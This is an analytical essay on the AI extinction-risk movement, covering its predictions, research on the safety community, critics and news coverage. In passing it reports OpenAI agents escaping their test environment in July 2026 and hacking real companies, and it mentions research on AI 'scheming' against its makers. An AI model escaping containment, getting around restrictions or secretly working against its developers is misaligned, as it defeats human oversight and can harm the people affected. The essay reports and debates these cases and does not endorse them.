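*Memetic Judo #1* also points out that nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Suppose ten past dangers each had an even chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten, but anyone alive to check the record would find ten survivals, just as if the dangers had been imaginary. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be counted.

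The point about survivorship bias is sound, but it doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions, because the bias only affects claims that everyone, or nearly everyone, will die. Ehrlich's famines and peak oil would both have left billions of witnesses. Survivors can also look for near misses. There were several during the Cold War, which is one reason to believe nuclear war was a real danger even though it never happened.

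Predictions about the stages before extinction can still count for or against the movement's theory, because people will be around to check them. If the theory is right, capable AI systems should sometimes grab resources or get around restrictions that stand in the way of their goals, long before they can overpower anyone. OpenAI's agents did something of this kind when they escaped their test environment in July 2026. If years of increasingly capable systems had produced nothing similar, the theory would have looked weaker. Advocates can't reasonably treat bad behaviour as confirmation and also treat good behaviour as a sign that the AI is hiding its intentions.

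### What the coffee comparison is meant to prove

Yann LeCun once compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as the blogger algon33 notes in *the doomers were right*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, wrote an essay in which he tried to work out what people hope to prove with such comparisons. It was also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024).

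People who cite failed predictions of doom may mean that most technologies turn out fine, Alexander suggests, but they also cite overpopulation, which isn't a technology. Or they may mean that the world never ends, but many of the failed warnings were about mass deaths rather than extinction, and plagues and wars have killed large numbers of people. A single false alarm could refute the claim that alarms are always right, but hardly anyone believes that.

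Alexander also considers whether the coffee example is meant to remind people of all the other moral panics they know about. But a different example would remind them of tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people worried about too little and too late. You would have to know which mistake is more common, and nobody has counted. Alexander admits that his own side does something similar. Stuart Russell likes to tell how Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is only one example, though it does show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

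Alexander is right about single examples. He is less convincing against someone like Landau-Taylor, who relies on a pattern in how such fears spread and tells readers to check each fear anyway. One of Alexander's readers suggested that the coffee comparison might rest on a sensible rule, that most threats are empty when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. In the case of AI, this rule gives more reason to be wary of a chief executive with shares to sell than of someone who has resigned from a well-paid job.

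Some of the past warnings were correct. Kings feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. Socrates, another of algon33's examples, argued that books would make people worse at memorising things, and few people today can recite a long poem.

### Which warnings about AI have failed

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at the same conference as Guo that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended. That criticism is fair only if advocates said those systems would end the world. One writer who sympathises with the movement asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and got none that qualified. This is weak evidence, because most people who saw the request were probably sympathetic too.

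Critics often cite claims that nobody made. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misuse such as misinformation, not extinction. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter gave no date for a disaster. The table lists claims that included dates.

| Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 2001, the institute now called MIRI expected its own AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020. | Failed |
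| Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. | Open until about 2028 |
| Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. | Open until 2043 |
| The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, while its authors' median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. | Open |
| Jacob Coxon said in 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. | Open until 2030 |

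The only clear failure in the table is the oldest entry, which was a hopeful forecast rather than a warning. Most of the others would be hard to prove wrong. For example, if every child conceived in 2022 reaches kindergarten, Yudkowsky can say that he never ruled it out. Pessimists Archive fairly uses his remark about these children to show how alarmist he is, but it isn't yet a failed prediction.

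Some advocates have damaged their credibility in other ways. In 2023 a policy group proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released models above that threshold without disaster. Stop AI reportedly demanded that developers delete all such models, saying they risked causing extinction, then removed the claim from its website. Members of the public who hear "we must stop this now" and then see nothing happen could understandably feel misled, even though a proposal to limit a technology is not a forecast that it will kill people.

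Yudkowsky now refuses to say when superintelligence will arrive. That protects him from being wrong about the date, but it leaves Brand's question unanswered. The writer who asked for failed predictions did answer it in early 2025, writing that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf.

### Sceptics' forecasts that AI has overtaken

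Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In January 2022 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman podcast that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, however powerful the system became. Within about a year, chatbots could answer such questions correctly. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about the danger from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought it was too remote to work on. Few researchers would now call it that remote. In 2023 Pessimists Archive mocked Yudkowsky for assuming that a superintelligence was "anywhere close to being built". Whether it was is still unsettled, but the sceptical position looks weaker than it did then.

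In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Yudkowsky, in a separate exchange with Paul Christiano, had put the chance at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. All of them had thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's probability was about seven times the superforecasters', so by the arithmetic used above, this one result favours his view of AI progress over theirs by about seven to one. It is not direct evidence of whether a superintelligence would kill anyone, just as rising carbon dioxide did not show that Ehrlich was right about famine.

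Nobody seems to have systematically graded recent forecasts by advocates and sceptics. The closest is an older study, *How We're Predicting AI*, which draws on 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates varied widely and looked no different from those of amateurs, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

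## What researchers have found by studying the community

Nobody can yet check most of the movement's forecasts, so several researchers have studied how its members come to believe them. These researchers describe a close-knit community that recruits students, funds its own research and often publishes it without outside review, and many insiders agree with that description. The studies affect how much weight outsiders should give to the fact that so many people in the community agree, though they can't show whether AI could cause human extinction.

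### How the community recruits and does research

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University wrote the best-known academic account of the AI safety community, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. In their view, it grew out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They analysed how the community forms and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

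Newcomers often find the community online. On forums such as LessWrong, they can discuss extinction with people who take it seriously. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, ranks problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and lists jobs that might help. In an interview on the Overthink podcast, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the listings included jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. She also said that the service had promoted AI safety as a neglected problem, but that the field has since received too much money for that description to fit.

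People on forecasting sites estimate when AI will match human abilities, and expecting this soon can change how researchers work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Many researchers instead post their findings on forums, where others quickly build on them.

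Prize competitions attract people who might not otherwise work on the subject. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly raise or lower its estimates of the danger from AI. His exchange went bankrupt two months later and the fund closed. Ahmed's team had begun its research by looking at who received the fund's money.

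Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruitment and research support each other. In their account, forecasts and papers persuade newcomers that the problem is urgent, and the newcomers then produce more of both. Donors who find this work convincing pay for more recruitment. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums at night. The student then realises that the community behind these career choices is also shaping how politicians and journalists think about AI.

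Much of this would also be true of cancer research, where professors recruit students, compete for grants and cite their friends. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only one community, so they can't show that it is more closed than others. They also looked where the most committed people gather, so they could easily have missed an engineer who worries about extinction but never posts about it.

Their paper appeared in a critical special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. Ahmed is also a critic, and wants journalists to ask the movement's leaders what society will have lost if those leaders are wrong. But she told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest",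 and that not all of them believed in longtermism or called themselves effective altruists. Some wore effective altruist merchandise but said they just liked the community.

### Replies from people in the field

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) acknowledges that members of a close-knit community could come to think alike, and proposes a code of conduct to prevent it. Researchers would have to share their work publicly, document how they reached their conclusions and let others verify them. This could help outsiders find mistakes, but only if they take the time to check the work.

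Others defend the community's habits as practical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to hire people he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

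The first of those answers should worry anyone who relies on their conclusions, because a researcher who talks only to colleagues will hear few objections that those colleagues haven't already thought of. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised this problem about studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its makers. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers. They compared the field to research in the 1970s on teaching apes to use language, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' signs. They asked for better experiments but did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

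Shared funding also connects the community. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Transformer discloses in the same article that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

### The comparison with religion

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they might be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail.

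In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by two AI optimists, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies. The prophets expected God to overthrow the wicked, create a perfect world and give the righteous glorious new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to escape death by moving their minds into machines, and they expected evolution and technological progress, rather than God, to bring this about.

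The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both hope and fear about technology. She attended a two-day conference at a British university on using technology to transform human beings, where about 60 people, mostly young white men, heard speakers look forward to the end of suffering and death. She also read discussions on LessWrong without taking part, and treats the forum as an example of despair. She has written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted by a LessWrong user in 2010, which suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help create it. Some readers were distressed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post.

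The basilisk resembles a story of divine judgement, but it was never a central belief of the movement. Other similarities to religion are more widespread. Many members expect the arrival of superintelligence to be a single turning point that leads to either a wonderful future or extinction. Some also see themselves as among the few who understood the danger in time. Ahmed complained of a "hero narrative" in which researchers doing fairly ordinary technical work imagine how history will remember them.

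The differences between the community and apocalyptic religions are at least as important as the similarities. Members give probabilities of extinction and sometimes change them after hearing objections, as some did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. William Miller's followers also revised their date for the end of the world, but only after it had passed. Most apocalyptic religions promise to rescue the faithful, whereas Nate Soares thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who warned about it.

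Singler's evidence comes from one forum and a conference of people who were mostly hopeful about technology, so it can't show how common religious patterns are among people who warn of extinction. The comparison with religion also depends on which features a scholar chooses. Many revolutionary political movements have also expected a turning point and trusted an enlightened minority to see it coming.

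### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper in the same 2024 issue of *First Monday*. They trace the interest in AGI to seven ideologies, which they call the "TESCREAL bundle" after the first letter of each.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome ageing and greatly increase their abilities. |
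| Extropianism | An early branch of transhumanism that valued endless growth and self-improvement. |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will bring a sudden turning point, and people should try to make it a good one. |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with technology and spread through space. |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better. |
| Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good, and do it. |
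| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. |

Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive in it. They also argue that nobody can properly test whether a system meant to do everything is safe, because engineers test a system against a stated purpose and such a system has none.

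The history is partly right. The extinction argument did spread first among enthusiasts of future technology, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports the objection that the label groups distinct ideas. Kurzweil looks forward to merging with superintelligent machines, while Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building them, so a label that covers both men can't explain why Yudkowsky wants a ban. It also poorly fits newer supporters such as Geoffrey Hinton, who came from mainstream AI research.

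Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student whose work Ahmed recommends, distinguishes the "public" effective altruism of animal welfare and pandemic prevention from a "core" concerned with AI and human extinction. She argues that the appealing causes help introduce the more disputed ones. Researchers could test this by asking members what they believed when they joined and what they believe now. Ahmed wonders how many recruits know about the distinction.

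The thesis is weakest as an argument against the warning itself, because someone can reject every ideology in the table and still think that a machine smarter than people would be hard to control. Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on their historical account, and a campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence could use it too.

### What insiders say

Interviews with the community's experts should show whether its members think alike. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, asking how AI might develop, how it might cause a catastrophe and what their field had done wrong. McLean asked them to give their own reasoning rather than defer to other people's opinions.

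They disagreed more than he expected. Seven accepted, at least partly, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or people gradually losing power. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like existing language models, while four expected something quite different. Interviewee Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He thought people might now be making the same mistake with language models.

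The insiders' criticisms of their own field overlap a good deal with those of Ahmed and other outsiders. The insiders said the field was too insular, relied too much on theory, lacked independent thought and put people off with weird or extreme views. Some thought supporting the leading AI companies had been a mistake, and others thought the same of calling for a pause. They did not agree on which mistakes mattered most.

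McLean looked for people with different opinions, so the interviews may exaggerate how much the field disagrees. They also leave out the people with the most extreme beliefs, because nobody at MIRI, which several interviewees criticised, was available. Everyone he chose already accepted, to some degree, that AI is an existential risk. The interviews are good evidence that members disagree about how a catastrophe might happen, but they aren't enough to tell whether members feel free to doubt that one will happen.

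### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased hiring software and wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, and many of them distrust people who warn of extinction. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same thing. He said he soon learned that the two communities "despise each other".

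Bristow and colleagues summarise each side's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers see safety researchers as a wealthy, mostly white and male group that diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers say that their critics use insults instead of arguments and underestimate how fast AI is improving. Bristow and colleagues warn that both descriptions are stereotypes, and add that the two groups support many of the same policies. They think much of the conflict comes from a simple disagreement over how likely an AI is to escape human control.

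In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between the two fields by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

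That figure overstates the division, because 51% of those authors had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the camps depends on very few people. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so the concentration mostly reflects how a few prolific authors connect any such network. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-author links, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

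The study also covers a much broader group than the extinction-risk movement. Many of its safety papers are on topics such as making software harder to trick, and it leaves out the forums and unreviewed papers where the movement publishes much of its work. Ethics researchers are insular too, since 68.2% of their collaborations were with each other, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers.

### What the academic papers assume

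Some academics have examined the movement's arguments instead of its members. In *AI going rogue?*, a review carried out largely at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions behind warnings of existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only briefly, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

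The researchers found many bold claims with little evidence. A considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed who owns the computers AI runs on, or what governments and the public might do about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about scenarios in which people slowly lose power to AI and hardly anyone resists, and the public reaction of September 2026 seems to strengthen it.

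The review is less useful for judging the movement's case. The standard argument requires only that an AI be capable and have the wrong goals, not that it be conscious. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected better reasoning, but the movement does much of its arguing on forums and in books. The 81 papers they reviewed may therefore include weak arguments that the movement's leading writers would reject, and leave out the strongest ones.

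Their account of who belongs to the movement is also doubtful. They list the investor Marc Andreessen among the longtermists who spread alarm about AI, and say he helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking. But in 2023 Andreessen published a manifesto that described "existential risk" as part of a campaign against technology.

### Why a belief's origins don't settle whether it is true

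Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A student may first hear about extinction from AI at a campus group with free pizza, but that doesn't affect whether engineers can control a superintelligence. The worry is also older than the movement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who founded the study of automatic control systems, warned in 1960 of a "catastrophe" if machines came to dominate people.

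When people offer agreement as evidence, it matters how they came to agree. Suppose ten people examine the argument for extinction, and each is twice as likely to accept it if it is sound as if it is flawed. If they judge it independently and all accept it, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them just trust the tenth, the odds only double. If a group admits only people who already accept the argument, its agreement is no evidence that the argument is sound, because the members would agree either way.

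The movement is somewhere between these extremes. Its members do examine the arguments, often at length, but people who find them unconvincing rarely join, and those who do have little reason to stay. This is a good reason to give outsiders' views more weight. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave much lower odds of catastrophe than people who work on existential risk. The surveyed researchers are less informed but more independent, though some had probably heard the movement's arguments in the news.

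Shared funding can distort the evidence even if every researcher is honest. If a donor worried about AI pays for most of the safety research, a team with reassuring results may struggle to get its next grant, and fewer such results will appear. AI companies have the opposite incentive. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

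None of this affects evidence that outsiders can check themselves. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents escaped their test environment, so nobody needs to trust MIRI or its donors to believe it.

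## How critics, journalists and politicians describe the movement

Critics say extinction warnings advertise AI, protect its biggest makers, draw attention away from present harms, and come from people too odd to trust with policy. President Trump and his allies describe the warnings as an attack on the industry. Some of these complaints are well supported, but they are mostly about who should make the rules for AI. Someone could accept all four of the critics' charges and still think a superintelligence would be dangerous.

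### Warnings as advertising

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that investors want their money to buy the most powerful technology in history.

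This argument depends on whether frightening people brings in money, so proof that the speakers mean what they say can't refute it. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so the companies seem to prefer selling convenience when they pay for advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI companies were worried about the public's dislike of AI even before Anthropic's staff spoke out. Investors may be harder to scare than customers, though. Comparing the companies' valuations just before and after a prominent warning would help settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

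In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger is part of the myth. But as Ball himself notes, Nick Bostrom made the case for extinction risk in his 2014 book. OpenAI was founded the following year, and by then MIRI, which had no product to sell, had been giving the warning for about a decade.

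Many of the people who warn of extinction today still have no product to sell. PauseAI's volunteers don't build AI, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, has put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition because he expects superhuman AI to end humanity, according to WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*.

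Coxon is a less clear case. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, but he still has a stake in OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. If warnings raise the value of AI companies, he could profit from his own. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested a temporary ban on improving its models, which seems unlikely to raise its share price.

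The companies may gain more from the warnings when they hire. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doomsday scenarios "sci-fi" and says they help the companies recruit certain kinds of people. Coxon's career fits this claim. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so fear of AI helped the company hire him. He later left because of the same fear.

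### Rules that suit the biggest companies

In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen applied an old phrase from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers", to the AI debate. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers liked it because it closed down their lawful competitors. Andreessen likened people who sincerely fear extinction to the Baptists. His bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to approve a few big AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

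Yann LeCun also worries about a few companies controlling AI. In remarks quoted by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, he called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he expects people to get all their information through AI.

There are some grounds for suspicion. In 2023, a policy group proposed strict controls that would have covered models already released, and Anthropic has lobbied for a bill that would limit the government's power to block dangerous models.

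The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, makes a much stronger accusation, calling Coxon's resignation "an op" to bring in rules that would eliminate Anthropic's competitors. Its main evidence is that staff at three groups campaigning for AI regulation reposted Coxon within 15 minutes, and that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund all three groups or their affiliates. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. That would explain why sympathisers were ready to spread his post, and their help with publicity is not evidence that Anthropic planned the resignation.

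Whether a rule would protect big companies also depends on the rule. A licensing system could suit a company with plenty of lawyers, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, since they are closest to building it. Andreessen answers that people who stand to profit from regulation use even sincere campaigners as cover, so the rules that pass may not be the ones the campaigners wanted. This is a good reason to read each bill closely, but it doesn't follow that every restriction on AI helps the companies it restricts.

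### Attention taken from present harms

In March 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They argued that AI's harms come from people and companies using it now, and that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from those harms.

Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a United States where drones fall on shoppers and hit passenger jets. The country sidelines its aviation experts and instead pays recent graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity. Greenwood thinks this is almost exactly how the real United States is handling AI, even though Americans worry more about jobs, data centres and scams than about extinction.

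The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms is more convincing about money and officials' time than about public concern. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about present harms. But a government that hires only people worried about superintelligence may know too little about scams.

It is hard to tell how much the movement is to blame for the lack of rules on present harms. TVW reported that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, and those limits would apply even if no one had warned of extinction. Greenwood also blames Trump's "war on nonprofits and academia" for weakening other sources of expertise. Some politicians work on both present and possible future harms. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has tried to protect children online and has written a bill with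 the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that deals partly with superintelligence.

### Oddness and insularity

Greenwood's title refers to the rationalists and their friends. Greenwood makes fun of their Harry Potter stories, group houses and sex parties, none of which affects whether their argument is right. The article's serious complaint is that safety researchers live and socialise with employees of the companies they are supposed to check. An aviation inspector who shared a house with an airline's managers would have a conflict of interest, even if they were all honest.

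In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, editor Josh Marshall also writes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people raising the alarm. In McLean's interviews, many insiders agreed that the field is insular.

A conflict of interest is a reason to give the job to somebody independent, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, as Greenwood's parable assumes. No leading aviation engineer ever warned about the parable's dogs with thumbs, whereas Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has warned about AI. OpenAI's agents have also already hacked real companies.

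Greenwood has a stronger case in complaining that safety researchers dismiss anyone who asks how the disaster would happen. The Daily Wire similarly complains that Coxon never explained how AI could go from hacking a website to killing everyone. Coxon has since said that he needs to work on this and that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", Gulf News reported.

### A tool of the industry and an enemy of it

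David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025) examined the claim for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology. She estimated that a small circle of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn, had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

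The donations don't explain what Americans fear about AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. Consistent with his view, extinction came last among the harms that Americans rated in a poll for ABC News in October 2026. Some of the money also went to technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which was unlikely to turn the public against those companies.

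Trump had already said that he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*) when he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). That day, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put him on speakerphone at a technology conference, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". He also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their companies. Two months later, members of his AI task force were looking for ways to persuade banks, power companies and other vital services to disclose cyberattacks carried out with AI (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*).

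People who call the movement a tool of the AI industry and people who call it an enemy of the industry are often talking about different members. Dario Amodei runs an AI company and wants rules it could operate under, while Nate Soares wants nobody to build superintelligence. A critic who treats both as one movement can accuse it of serving AI companies and of sabotaging them.

Many of the critics also have something to gain or lose.

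| Critic | Description of the warnings | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | A hoax and a conspiracy against America | Treats the AI boom as part of his legacy |
| David Sacks | Propaganda paid for by rich donors | Works in venture capital and advises Trump |
| Jensen Huang | Irresponsible predictions of armageddon | Sells the chips that AI companies need |
| Marc Andreessen | Cover for companies that want protection | Invests in technology start-ups |
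| Yann LeCun | Exaggerated fears that could concentrate power | Founded a new AI company, AMI Labs |
| Emily Bender | A distraction from people whom AI harms now | Co-wrote *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype |
| Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade | Science fiction that helps companies recruit | Sits on an OpenAI council |

Having a stake doesn't make any of them wrong, and the movement has stakes too. MIRI depends on donors who find its argument convincing, and Soares has a book to sell. Guerrero-Saade's stake makes his criticism slightly more persuasive, because he is accusing companies like the one he advises.

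### The word "doomer"

In the 2000s, people used "doomer" for those who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. By early 2024 it was a common insult in arguments about AI, and journalists applied it to officials too. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a reported staff revolt at a federal standards agency over plans to give Paul Christiano a post at the new AI Safety Institute. The article called him a "leading AI doomer" who saw a 50/50 chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a post reproduced in the article gave his estimate more narrowly, as a 50% chance of doom *once* AI reaches human level.

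Sacks has applied the word "doomer" more broadly. In August 2025 he dismissed "doomer" stories about AI, along with predictions of mass job losses, as overhyped, according to Fortune's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025). By November he was including everything from think tanks to blogs in the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Used this way, the word covers both Soares and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but wants safety tests.

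Some supporters have adopted the language of doom themselves. Liron Shapira, who wants stronger AI safeguards, calls his podcast *Doom Debates* and asks guests for their "P(Doom)".

Trump has taken over one of the movement's terms. He renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in a September executive order and later called people who refuse to use the name "THE ENEMY", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The article warns that the new name makes superintelligence sound like something America should race to build. The name also makes the debate harder to follow, because campaigners who want to ban superintelligence can now seem to want to ban chatbots.

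### News coverage before and after September 2026

Extinction was a small part of English-language news coverage of AI's harms between January 2022 and October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries and used a language model to identify and classify the harms they mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 7.24% covered existential risk (about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the whole collection).

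Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. This doesn't fit The Daily Wire's portrayal of a left-wing scare, though the coverage may have changed since. The percentages are rough, because the language model's classifications of harms often differed from those of human coders. The researchers also could not access roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages.

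*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-wing outlets in the United States wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-wing outlets wrote most about economic and environmental harms. *Disappointment or hype?* found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious about AI and wrote more about its present uses than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. So any industry influence on those papers seems to have made their coverage more positive, whereas Ball's argument would suggest it made coverage more apocalyptic.

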